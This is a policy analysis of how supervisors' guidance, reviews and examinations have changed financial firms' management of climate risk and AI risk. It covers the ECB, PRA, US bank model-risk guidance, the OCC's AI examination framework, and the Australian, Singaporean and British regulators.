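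No bank had paid a penalty by the end of 2024, so if penalties contributed to the improvement up to then, it was because banks expected them. *ECB Takes a Stand Against Climate Risk Laggards*, an earlier commentary from the consultancy PwC, noted that every bank the ECB had threatened with periodic penalties until then had complied in time. Crédit Agricole's case also suggests that a binding decision can get a bank to act when the guide's expectations have not. The ECB issued the decision more than three years after the guide, and the bank seems to have met the requirement about six months later.

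However, the evidence is much better on when banks changed than on why, and the order of events does not prove that the threat caused the deeper changes. A bank has to identify its exposures before it can price them or set limits, so the harder work would have come later anyway. Banks also had reason to expect consequences before November 2022, because the ECB had imposed some binding requirements in 2021 and could do more. Most likely, questions and feedback got banks to set up basic systems, and deadlines made them use those systems sooner.

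In 2022 alone, the ECB also ran its first climate stress test, reviewed commercial property loans, checked banks' disclosures and began to include climate risk in on-site inspections. The inspections may have mattered more than the thematic review, as inspections seem to have done for commercial property loans.

European lawmakers were meanwhile writing climate risk into the capital requirements directive, the main EU law on how supervisors oversee banks, and Delano reported that Elderson urged banks to align with it. Some banks may have been preparing for the law rather than responding to the guide. Energy prices also rose sharply in 2022, and floods struck Valencia in 2024, giving banks with exposed borrowers other reasons to act. The ECB applied its programme to all the large banks it supervises, so there is no comparison group of similar banks from which to estimate how much would have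 happened without it.

The measurements also have problems. The 2022 review found leading practices in at least one area at a quarter of banks, so the later figure of 3 percent for the same year must come from a stricter or broader test. The ECB also graded the results of its own programme, though it used the same standard for both dates, according to its *Good practices for climate and nature risk management*. But a practice that was leading in 2022 may have been ordinary two years later.

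None of these figures shows whether banks now lose less money to climate risk. In 2022 the ECB said that many banks had set targets and limits that were too loose to affect their existing loans. In 2026 it found that every bank it supervised had a "foundational architecture" but warned that many might still be significantly underestimating the risks, according to ESG Post's *ECB updates good practices toolkit to address underestimation*.

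### The Bank of England's quieter approach

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published its climate expectations in April 2019, more than a year before the ECB's guide. It followed up with letters to chief executives in 2020 and 2022, and asked firms to implement the expectations fully by the end of 2021. The PRA can fine firms and make them hold more capital, but it has escalated much less visibly on climate than the ECB has.

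On 3 December 2025 the PRA replaced its 2019 statement with *SS5/25* (2025), which covers governance, risk management, scenario analysis, data and disclosure. Under the new statement, a firm works out how climate change could affect its business, then manages the risks in proportion to its exposure. Firms had six months to compare their practices with the new expectations but did not have to close the gaps in that time, according to the law firm HFW in *PRA publishes its final updated supervisory statement on managing climate-related risks*.

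KPMG (2025) predicted that firms would need a "significant uplift" to meet the new expectations. This might mean that six years of guidance and letters had achieved little, or equally that the PRA was now asking for more. KPMG also has a commercial interest in the prediction, since it sells advice to firms that need to catch up. PillarIQ's *SS5/25*, an anonymous commentary and so a weak source, reports that the PRA thought firms had made progress but that their understanding was uneven.

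That sounds much like the ECB's findings, but the similarity doesn't show that the penalties made little difference, because the PRA has not published a bank-by-bank count that matches the ECB's. To compare the two approaches fairly, someone would have to grade British and euro area banks by the same standard and allow for differences in their loans and in the laws they face.

### Why firms' own answers can mislead

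A self-assessment costs a supervisor little and can cover every firm at once. However, firms learn from each round which answers the supervisor wants. If last year's form asked whether the board discusses climate risk, a bank can put the subject on one agenda and answer yes this year.

People are more reluctant to admit a failing when they know the authorities disapprove of it. *A guilt-free strategy increases self-reported non-compliance with COVID-19 preventive measures* describes a Canadian survey in which some respondents were asked questions with face-saving wording. They were about 10 percentage points more likely than the other respondents to admit ignoring official instructions, such as wearing a mask in public. For risky behaviour that the government had not banned, the gap was only about 3 points. The respondents were individuals, but a manager who answers to a supervisor with the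 power to penalise the firm has at least as much reason to be guarded.

A firm's self-assessment can also be honest but wrong. In the ECB's 2022 review, 21 banks did not report material exposure to climate risk, and the ECB found that none of them had comprehensively assessed its main portfolios and types of risk. Meanwhile, the share of all banks that considered themselves materially exposed rose to more than 80 percent, which the ECB attributed largely to better assessments. A rise in reported risk can therefore be a sign of progress, just as reported bad loans can rise under a tough examiner.

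Survey rounds are hard to compare when the questions change. *A review and evaluation of the use of longitudinal approaches* (2019), a paper on business surveys, recommends keeping the questions and their order fixed. It also notes that question order should affect answers less in business surveys, because they tend to ask for clearly defined numbers. Supervisors' questions about governance are rarely so exact. A supervisor also has good reason to change the form as its understanding improves, so it may have to accept less comparable results to keep the questionnaire useful.

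The firms that answer a voluntary survey may differ from those that don't. *Bribery, Secrecy, and Communication* (2025) sampled 2,000 firms in Tajikistan, but only 501 took part, and 429 gave complete answers to sensitive questions about bribes and delays. Small firms with little capital were under-represented. A supervisor can avoid some of this by making its questionnaire compulsory, but the answers may still depend on whether a bank gives it to a risk manager or to someone in public relations. The same problems affect surveys about AI.

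Even a well-designed survey has trouble separating real progress from practice at answering. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) points out that researchers have long known that being interviewed changes people's later answers. If every firm answers its first questionnaire in the same year, by the second round they have all had a year to improve and to learn what to say.

Staggering the questionnaire would help show whether it changes firms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supervisor sends it to a random half of firms in the first year and to all of them in the second. In the first year, 40 percent say they test their exposure to floods. In the second, 60 percent of the firms that answered before say so, compared with 52 percent of those answering for the first time. About 12 points of the 20-point rise would then have happened without the first survey, and the other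 8 would be its effect. Inspectors could visit a sample from each half to find out whether those 8 points reflect more testing or just better answers. This experiment would provide better evidence than anything in the ECB's or the PRA's record, although the firms would still know that the supervisor had other powers.

### Help for firms that are willing but unsure

Defenders of reviews can reply that some firms will change without a threat. In 2020 few banks knew how to use a flood map or an emissions forecast in a loan decision, and a bank that wanted to try had few examples to follow. A supervisor that reviews a hundred banks can show each one how it compares with the others and what they have managed to do.

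The ECB's 2022 review gives this argument some support. Supervisors found leading practices in 25 of the 30 areas they investigated, even though few banks were strong overall. Most banks could therefore learn something from another bank, and the ECB published a collection of examples with the results. A competitor's example also makes it harder for a bank to claim that the task is impossible. The updated collection draws on more than 60 institutions and includes simpler methods for smaller banks (Elderson, 2026, *Good practices for advancing climate and nature-related risk management*). In Britain, Kistnassamy and Ford expected the added detail in the PRA's new statement to help firms understand good practice (2025, *Newsflash*).

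Such examples may have sped up the improvement after 2022, but they appeared on the same day as the deadlines, so their separate effect is unknown. They probably matter most when a firm would benefit from better risk management and mainly lacks the knowledge. They offer less to a firm that would have to turn away profitable customers. Feedback did not work for every bank, even on the basics. Roughly one in ten made no material progress between 2021 and 2022. Some of these banks had been unable to finish what they had planned, and others had not acted on the ECB's feedback.

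## Has guidance on model risk changed how US banks manage AI?

Guidance on model risk probably changed how large US banks manage the statistical models behind lending and fraud detection, including models that use machine learning, but most of the evidence is indirect. Model risk is the risk of loss from a quantitative model that is wrong or wrongly used. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced the main guidance, which dated from 2011, with a milder version that leaves out the newest kinds of AI. Later that year, the OCC and FDIC limited when examiners can criticise a bank, so the effect of the new guidance will depend more on whether banks find it useful.

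### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the guidance that bankers call SR 11-7. They defined a model as any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into a numerical estimate. A model might estimate the chance that a borrower will default, or the value of a bond that rarely trades. It can do harm if it contains an error, or if it is sound but staff use it for a purpose its builders never intended.

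The agencies said that a bank should have:

- an inventory of its models, covering those in use, in development and recently retired;
- independent validation, in which people who neither built the model nor depend on it check its theory, data and results;
- "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed;
- continuing monitoring, with a review of each model at least once a year.

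Suppose a bank builds a credit card lending model that predicts a default rate of 3 percent. A validator tests it on customers whose records the builders did not use, compares it with a simpler model and asks how it would perform in a recession. The bank then starts using the model, and 5 percent of the new customers default. Monitoring should reveal the gap, and effective challenge determines whether the bank then corrects the model or explains the gap away.

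The guidance's definition of a model did not depend on technique, so it covered machine-learning models that estimated default risk. Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, confirmed in a 2018 speech that the guidance applied to AI. In 2021, the agencies published a statement on how it applied to systems that look for money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists that statement among the documents it has withdrawn.

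Machine learning made models harder to validate. A validator can read a formula with ten variables and judge whether each one makes sense, but cannot do the same for a model with thousands of interacting inputs. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, did not fit the guidance's definition of a model well. A chatbot that drafts letters to customers does not obviously produce a numerical estimate, so a bank could dispute whether it was a model.

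### Did banks change?

Large banks now commonly have a department that reviews models. In April 2026 the agencies described detailed records of models as "common industry practice" in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The agencies are in a good position to know because they examine these banks, but they gave no figures and did not say that the 2011 guidance was the cause.

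Banks changed their practices more slowly than their organisation charts. In January 2012, nine months after the guidance came out, JPMorgan Chase's investment office began using a new model, approved by the bank's own reviewers, to measure how much its trades could lose. A task force at the bank later found that staff had copied data by hand between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The trades lost about $6 billion that year, and the OCC's January 2013 order against the bank listed inadequate model risk management among the bank's failings. A validation report is therefore weak evidence that anyone has seriously tested a model.

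Other banks besides JPMorgan also had problems managing their models. In August 2013 the Federal Reserve published a review of how large banks planned their capital. It found that the weaker banks could not identify all the models they used for this planning and had not reviewed some of the important ones.

For much of the 2010s, the Federal Reserve could object to a large bank's capital plan, and so restrict its dividends, partly because of poor models or controls. This gave large banks a strong reason to improve both. Stress tests also required banks to build many new models, so they would have needed more validators even without SR 11-7. Growth in validation staff therefore does not show how much the guidance contributed.

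Complaints from the industry are another sign that the guidance had some force. Rob Nichols, the head of the American Bankers Association, said in April 2026 that supervisors had often evaluated banks' AI under the old framework, and that this had caused uncertainty and "adversely impacted banks' ability to innovate" (ABA Banking Journal, *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance*, 2026). Nichols represents banks and had reason to exaggerate the harm, but banks would have had little reason to lobby against guidance they could ignore. If he is right, SR 11-7 kept banks from adopting some AI systems, which avoided the risks of those systems but also gave up their benefits.

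The studies of examiners' hours, visits and contacts do not settle the question, because they did not measure how banks control their models. Comparing banks with different supervisors could help, because the FDIC did not adopt the 2011 guidance until June 2017, according to the OCC. For six years, the guidance applied to banks under the Federal Reserve or the OCC but not to similar banks under the FDIC. If it mattered, the banks under the Federal Reserve or the OCC should have hired validators and corrected bad models sooner. The comparison would probably understate the effect, since banks under the FDIC could read the guidance and copy it. It would also provide little evidence about the very largest banks, which mostly have other supervisors.

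### Credit unions as a comparison

Credit unions offer another possible comparison. In its 2025 report on AI in finance, the GAO concluded that the model risk guidance from their federal supervisor, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), was too limited in scope and detail. It recommended that the NCUA broaden the guidance to cover more kinds of models. The GAO also noted that the NCUA, unlike bank supervisors, cannot examine the technology companies that serve the institutions it supervises.

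That difference in powers complicates the comparison, because if credit unions managed AI less carefully than banks, the cause could be thin guidance or the NCUA's lack of access to vendors. Most credit unions are also small and buy their models from other companies. A fair test would match a credit union with a bank of similar size that uses the same vendor's credit model, then check whether each had tested the model on its own customers. The GAO reviewed the quality of oversight and did not set out to make that kind of comparison.

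### The milder guidance of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The new version keeps the main ideas, including effective challenge, but narrows the scope and leaves more to each bank's judgement.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
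| Models | Any quantitative method that meets the definition | Complex methods only, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how it changes |
| Independence | Reviewers separate from builders and users | Rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Generative and agentic AI | Unclear | Out of scope |

The guidance may still apply to smaller banks if they use unusually many or unusually complex models, or if their business goes beyond traditional community banking. For other smaller banks, the change had already begun in 2025, when the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

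The new text also states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This changes little legally, because the 2021 rule on guidance already barred such criticism. But it may matter inside a bank, because a manager who wants to skip a costly validation can now cite the guidance itself.

A footnote limits this promise. The agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem, in the Federal Reserve's words, from "insufficient management of model risk". A bank that ignores the guidance therefore still has to manage the risk of losses from a bad model.

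In a hypothetical example, a bank that earns $500 million a year approves loans with an untested machine-learning model that understates losses by 2 percentage points. If the bank has $500 million of these loans, the error costs $10 million, or 2 percent of a year's profit, and an examiner would probably struggle to call that material. If it has $15 billion of them, the error costs $300 million, and the examiner would have a strong case for an MRA or even an enforcement action, although the neglect is the same. The OCC explained in its August bulletin that it and the FDIC apply a lower threshold for material harm at riskier banks, so a smaller loss might count at a bank with thin capital.

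The exclusion of generative and agentic AI is harder to justify by risk alone, because agentic AI can take actions such as sending a payment. The agencies called both technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose their own controls. Nichols welcomed this because it removed a source of uncertainty. But banks then had detailed federal advice for a conventional credit model and much less for a system that could move money by itself. The agencies said they would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

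### A guide for examining "super intelligence"

On November 4, 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. Following a September executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies it previously called AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

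The framework has sixteen components, on subjects from privacy to internal audit, and a sample method for sorting AI uses by risk. Examiners should pay most attention to what would happen if a system failed, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The April guidance would not count the simple agent as a model if its rules had no statistical or economic theory behind them.

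Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes what examiners may look for. Before launch, a bank may record what a system is for, which data it can reach, which actions it can take and when a person must step in. For some uses, a person approves each action in advance, while for others a person watches the system and can stop it. The bank may also monitor rare failures that could do serious damage, as well as average performance. It may test how it would suspend its more consequential systems and keep the business running.

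These practices concern conduct more than paperwork. For example, an examiner can ask staff to show how they would shut down a payment agent, which would be hard for a bank with only a policy document. The framework may therefore be more useful than a questionnaire about whether a bank has an AI policy.

The OCC says its framework for bank examiners creates no supervisory expectations and that banks need not use it, even to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Under the framework, examiners should consider how AI affects familiar risks, such as bad loans or operational failures, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk.

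### Will banks treat the questions as a standard?

Many banks will probably follow the AI guidance for examiners, because a bank that knows what an examiner may ask has good reason to prepare an answer. Schroeder (2026) reported in a Reuters story, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, that banks "typically comply closely with such guidance" although it is not legally binding. In February, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler made a similar prediction about a different voluntary framework, which has 230 control objectives for AI in finance. In *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the firm told clients that such frameworks become "examination scaffolding", and that examiners would ask who owns each control and where to find it. Law firms profit when banks prepare for examinations, so their predictions deserve some caution, but this one fits what Parrillo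 heard from closely monitored firms.

The framework's wording could add to the pressure. The OCC says banks do not have to define a separate risk appetite for AI (a statement of how much AI risk the board will accept), but under one of the framework's components the board and senior managers may establish one, according to Morrison Foerster. A cautious compliance officer who reads both passages may decide that having one is safer.

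Widespread adoption could also give the framework indirect legal weight. If most large banks limit what their AI agents can do without approval, an examiner could argue that such limits are now part of the accepted standard of prudence. The examiner would still have to show likely material harm, so the lack of such limits would not by itself be grounds for action against a bank.

However, the threat behind examiners' questions is weaker than it was under SR 11-7. Under the joint rule on MRAs, which took effect two days before the OCC issued the framework, many gaps in AI controls would draw only an observation rather than an MRA. Banks may therefore copy the cheap parts of the framework, such as inventories and job descriptions, and hesitate over the expensive ones, such as having a person approve each transaction. Ratings will keep some pressure on banks, since a bank cannot be sure how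 examiners will judge its management.

### The state examiners' playbook

State supervisors published their own guide first. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors released it on September 16, 2026, to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The guide includes questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers of risk (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

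State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, so the playbook could reach many of the smaller banks that the April guidance mostly leaves out. It could also reach some of the nonbank lenders that might gain business if banks became more cautious about AI. The joint rule on MRAs binds the OCC and FDIC but not state agencies, which can set their own thresholds for criticism. However, the leniency that Agarwal and colleagues found among state examiners could weaken the playbook's effect. A list of questions helps an inexperienced examiner start asking about AI, but the examiner still needs enough expertise to recognise a poor answer.

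Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of rules.

### The dispute over raising the bar for criticism

The new limits on MRAs partly determine whether examiners can use those tools. The OCC and FDIC proposed their limits in October 2025 and received 36 comments. The Federal Reserve raised its own threshold for MRAs the same month.

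Supporters of the limits argue that examiners had come to write rules in private. The American Action Forum, a think tank that presents their case, says MRAs "often operate as de facto mandates". If examiners tell twenty banks to adopt the same AI control, they have in effect made a rule without seeking public comment. One commenter complained that many findings had nothing to do with financial risk and took up more and more of bank employees' time.

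The OCC and FDIC agreed that examiners' attention is limited and should go to the largest dangers. In the Federal Register (2026), they cited the failures of March 2023, when depositors rapidly withdrew money from Silicon Valley Bank and others with serious financial weaknesses. An examiner who spends a week on the format of an AI inventory has less time to find such weaknesses. The OCC also published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time, as Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) noted. This makes it easier for a bank to challenge an unreasonable criticism.

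Opponents replied that examiners should have more discretion, because the 2008 crisis had shown how quickly banks' products can change while written rules lag behind. They also warned that banks might raise short-term profits by neglecting controls, and that a focus on individual banks overlooks dangers to the whole system. This last objection seems especially relevant to AI. If many banks rely on the same vendor's model, one fault could affect them all, even if the likely loss at each bank is too small for an MRA.

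In October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called on the agencies to scrap the new policies because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. A weakness in computer security may cause no loss for years and then a very large one in a day, so an examiner who must first link the weakness to material financial harm may act too late.

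The joint rule does let examiners issue an MRA before harm occurs, if they could reasonably expect that harm under "current or reasonably foreseeable conditions". As AI makes attacks cheaper and more common, weaknesses that once seemed minor may meet that test. But an examiner has to make this case for each bank, and a cautious examiner may wait until another bank has been attacked. The rule also deals poorly with harm to customers. If a faulty AI system wrongly freezes thousands of accounts, the bank may lose little money. The examiner could then issue an MRA only if the bank had broken a banking law.

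### How a study could use these changes

To test whether banks keep up their model controls when guidance no longer covers them, researchers could compare banks just above the $30 billion marker with banks just below it, before and after April 2026.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that banks above the size threshold independently validated 80 percent of their new machine-learning models before the change and 78 percent afterwards, while banks below it went from 70 to 58 percent. Leaving the guidance's scope would then account for about 10 points of the smaller banks' 12-point decline, because the larger banks' rate also fell by 2 points.

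Few US banks have close to $30 billion in assets, which makes such an estimate imprecise. If each group had 20 banks, and changes typically varied by 20 points from bank to bank, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way, and the study could not rule out that the guidance had no effect. Researchers could include banks further from $30 billion to get a larger sample, but a bank with $10 billion in assets is a poor match for one with $80 billion.

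The size cutoff is also not strict, because the guidance can still apply to a smaller bank with complex models. The larger banks got milder guidance at the same time, so the comparison would show the effect of leaving the guidance's scope, not the full effect of SR 11-7. The "before" period would have to end by about September 2025, since the Federal Reserve changed its approach to MRAs that October and the OCC eased its position on annual validation for community banks the same year.

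Researchers could also check whether the same bank tests a machine-learning credit model, which the April guidance covers, more thoroughly than a generative AI assistant, which it does not. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and a bank may find generative AI harder to test whatever the guidance covers. It would be more informative to see whether the gap narrowed more at national banks than at state-chartered banks of similar size after the OCC's November framework, although the state playbook might have prompted the state-chartered banks to act as well.

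The choice of outcome matters as much as the comparison. Counting how often validators delayed a launch or forced a change to a model would be better than counting AI policies. The gap between predicted and actual defaults would come closer to measuring risk. Most of this information is in confidential bank and examination records, so supervisors would have to run the study themselves or give researchers access. Outsiders could count job advertisements for model validators, but those would not show whether banks listened to the validators they hired.

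## What do financial supervisors find when they check how firms manage AI risk?

Supervisors in Australia, Singapore and Britain have found that most of the financial firms they checked accept the need to manage AI risk, but many have not put working controls in place. All three countries have relied mainly on general rules and non-binding guidance rather than binding rules written for AI.

### Australian firms accept the standards but few apply them to AI

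The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, which manage retirement savings. In late 2025 it reviewed how some of the largest used AI. On 30 April 2026 it sent its findings and expectations to every firm it supervises.

All the firms in the review were adopting AI, APRA (2026) reported, and many were trying it in work such as software engineering, loan applications and insurance claims. Most accepted that APRA's existing standards covered AI risk, but few had put governance into practice. Firms tended to treat AI as "just another technology", so they overlooked problems such as biased models and models whose behaviour changes over time. APRA described these weaknesses:

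- Many boards lacked the technical knowledge to challenge managers, and boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations.
- Few firms continuously checked whether their models were becoming less accurate or more biased.
- Firms had weak controls over changing an AI system or taking it out of use.
- Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI.
- Firms had not adapted their systems for controlling access to data and software to AI agents.
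- Some firms depended on one supplier for several uses of AI, and few had tested how they would replace a critical supplier.

Many firms also relied on written policies, or on checks after the event, to stop staff from using unapproved AI tools. Telling staff not to paste customer records into a public chatbot changes a bank's policy on paper, but blocking the chatbot on the bank's computers changes its practice.

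The letter has no legal force of its own, but APRA's prudential standards are binding. APRA wrote that if firms failed to manage AI risks adequately, it would take "stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, pursue enforcement". In its media release, APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage" but expected a significant improvement.

The firms had fallen short even though APRA could already have penalised them. They may have thought APRA was unlikely to penalise them over AI, much as US banks seem to have doubted that supervisors would act on the leveraged lending guidance. The letter gave them a reason to reconsider. It will be hard to measure whether they respond, because APRA described most of the gaps with words such as "few" and "many" instead of figures.

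### Singapore's eight years from principles to guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, has rarely called its earlier work on AI inadequate, but its additions at each step suggest where that work fell short.

According to the law firm Linklaters, MAS issued 14 principles in 2018 on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. A bank could agree that its credit model should be fair without knowing how to test whether it was. From November 2019, MAS worked with a group of firms on assessment methods, software and case studies to help banks apply the principles. Generative AI later created new problems, such as convincing but false answers, and in November 2023 a project involving MAS and several banks produced a separate risk framework for generative AI.

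These documents could not show what banks were doing, so MAS reviewed selected banks in mid-2024. According to MAS's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), most had written principles for using AI responsibly, but only some had linked those principles to specific controls and to the teams responsible for them. This was six years after MAS issued its own principles. Most of the banks also kept a formal inventory of where they used AI.

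The review probably gives a favourable picture of banks, because MAS chose which banks to review and set out to collect good practices for others to copy, not to count failures. MAS did not report how many banks followed each practice.

MAS had reviewed only banks, although it encouraged other financial firms to learn from the results. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines for all financial firms, which Fintech News Singapore described as building on the review. *From principles to practice*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that under the draft a firm would list its uses of AI and rate each one by how much harm a failure could do, how complex the system was and how heavily the firm relied on it. The firm would then apply stricter controls to the riskier uses. For example, a chatbot that answers customers directly would need more testing than one that drafts replies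 for staff to check.

Firms still needed to know what this would involve in daily work. In March 2026 MAS published a toolkit developed with 24 banks, insurers and other companies, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures. Its handbook has 17 broad recommendations, each with practical steps. The companies' involvement probably made the advice more realistic, because firms know which controls are workable, but they also had an interest in recommending what they already did.

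MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. As Tan (2026), in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*, reported, firms can introduce them in two phases:

- From 7 October 2027, firms should have board oversight of AI and systems for identifying, recording and rating their uses of it.
- By 7 October 2028, they should have controls over the whole life of each AI system, such as testing and monitoring, and the staff and technology to support them.

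Large banks already seem to do much of what MAS wants done by the first date, so the second date will be a better test of whether the guidelines change practice. MAS plans to ask firms in 2027 what further guidance they need on AI agents.

The guidelines are not legally binding, although Digital Policy Alert lists them as "requirements" that enter "into force". MAS makes binding rules through other instruments, such as notices. Breaching a guideline is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but a firm's record of following guidelines can affect how risky MAS considers it. Hogan Lovells, writing about the draft, expected MAS to look at AI governance more often in routine inspections. The guidelines are therefore backed by supervisory power, as US banking guidance is.

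### British firms have more policies and depend more on suppliers

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers and oversees markets, surveyed firms about AI in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. They published the latest results on 26 October 2026. The table draws on the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and on two reports about the 2026 survey, DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). A high-materiality system is one a firm considers especially important, for instance because it affects many customers or a lot of money.

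| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Firms with AI policies, principles or similar | – | 82% | 94% |
| AI systems that came from suppliers | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems that came from suppliers | – | 35% | 53% |

The 2026 survey had 196 respondents, of which 105 answered the full set of questions, while the 2024 survey had 118 respondents. The Bank and the FCA warned that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparisons. The two figures for policies are especially hard to compare because the 2024 figure covers firms that were using AI and the 2026 figure covers firms that completed the full survey.

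In 2026, almost all the firms that completed the full survey had an AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, periodic system reviews or tests for data leaks. This contrast is more reliable than a comparison between years because it comes from the same firms at the same time. The contrast matches what APRA found in Australia.

The figure for monitoring was much higher in the 2024 survey than in the 2026 survey, probably because their questions covered different things. Comparing the two would therefore be very misleading. In 2024, 88 percent of firms using AI reported that they used measures such as accuracy to track how well their models worked. A firm can measure a model's accuracy before launch, or once a year, without monitoring it continuously.

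In 2024, 34 percent of firms said they completely understood the AI they used and 46 percent said they partly did. The Bank attributed the gaps in understanding largely to systems from suppliers. In the 2026 survey, firms were asked separately about AI they had built themselves and AI from suppliers. Wraight reports that 77 percent of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their own AI, but only 24 percent did so for suppliers' AI, for which 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

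This matters more as suppliers provide more of the important systems. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of high-materiality systems rose and the share from suppliers grew from 35 to 53 percent, so the number from suppliers must have risen by more than half, although some of that increase may reflect the larger sample. The Bank's supervisors had issued principles for managing model risk in 2023. Three years later, 54 percent of respondents found it difficult to apply such principles to suppliers' models, which was the most common governance problem in the survey.

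The figures for all AI systems may not reflect a typical firm, because the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43 percent of the total. If the share of systems that came from suppliers had risen from 33 to 47 percent at those ten firms and stayed at 33 percent at every other firm, the overall share would still have risen to the 39 percent that the survey reported.

Firms were more cautious with AI agents. Of those that completed the full survey, 80 percent had deployed agents, but only 2 percent had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as making payments or trades. Supervisors may have encouraged this caution, but banks also have their own reasons not to let unfamiliar software move money.

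### Parliament accuses the authorities of waiting

Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the British approach in a report on 20 January 2026. By waiting to see what happened, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were "not doing enough to manage the risks", it argued, in words quoted by Jones (2026), in *Financial services exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks*. It made three main requests:

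- The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests specific to AI.
- The FCA should publish detailed guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on how well senior managers need to understand AI.
- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the same date, which would bring them under direct oversight.

In her letter to the committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the charge of waiting. She pointed to the 2023 principles, the surveys and several rounds of talks with firms. Supervisors had also made AI a priority for 2026. She agreed that stress tests were useful and said the Bank was studying scenarios in which AI affected the economy and markets. It was also adding AI to its tests of how the financial sector would cope with cyberattacks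 and other disruptions.

Breeden and the committee disagree partly about what counts as action. Most of the work Breeden listed produces information or advice, while the committee wanted tests, deadlines and new uses of legal power. The later survey gives the committee some support, because many firms still lacked basic monitoring, but it does not show that stricter rules would have worked better. Breeden could also point out that firms had told the Bank they saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely. However, firms usually prefer flexible rules, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the rules control risk.

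The FCA took a similar position to the Bank. According to Linklaters, it argued that its existing rules, such as the duty to seek good outcomes for retail customers, were flexible enough to cover AI. In June it confirmed that it did not plan to introduce AI-specific rules, the accountancy firm Buzzacott noted in *AI in asset management*.

In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). According to Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026), a media alert summarised the problems as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The FCA's paper came out before the committee's deadline, but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that it did little to clarify what the FCA expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). A manager may recognise a poor example and still not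 know how much improvement would be enough.

The Treasury acted on the third request by designating parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, which supervisors were due to begin overseeing on 13 July 2026. Breeden's letter shows that officials were already gathering evidence for the decision, though the committee may have sped it up. The list includes large cloud providers but not specialist AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Banks remain responsible for checking their own suppliers.

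### Controls can improve and still fall behind

Supervisors compare what firms do with what they need to do, so they may find a growing gap even when firms improve. For example, a hypothetical bank has 20 AI systems in 2024 and tests 15 of them. By 2026 it has 60 and tests 36. The share tested has fallen from 75 to 60 percent, and the number of untested systems has risen from 5 to 24. A supervisor would be right to report that governance had not kept pace with the bank's use of AI, even though guidance could have been the reason the bank tested 21 more systems.

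None of the three countries offers a comparison group that could settle this, because the supervisors addressed their expectations to whole groups of firms. Data protection law, customer complaints and their own mistakes also gave firms reasons to manage AI better. Large retailers and telephone companies might serve as a rough comparison, since they use AI for customer service and fraud detection but have no equivalent supervisor. But banks had long experience of checking statistical models before any of this guidance appeared, which retailers probably lacked.

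Comparisons between countries are also unreliable. APRA published common weaknesses and MAS published good practices, so their reports would differ even if banks in Australia and Singapore managed AI equally well.

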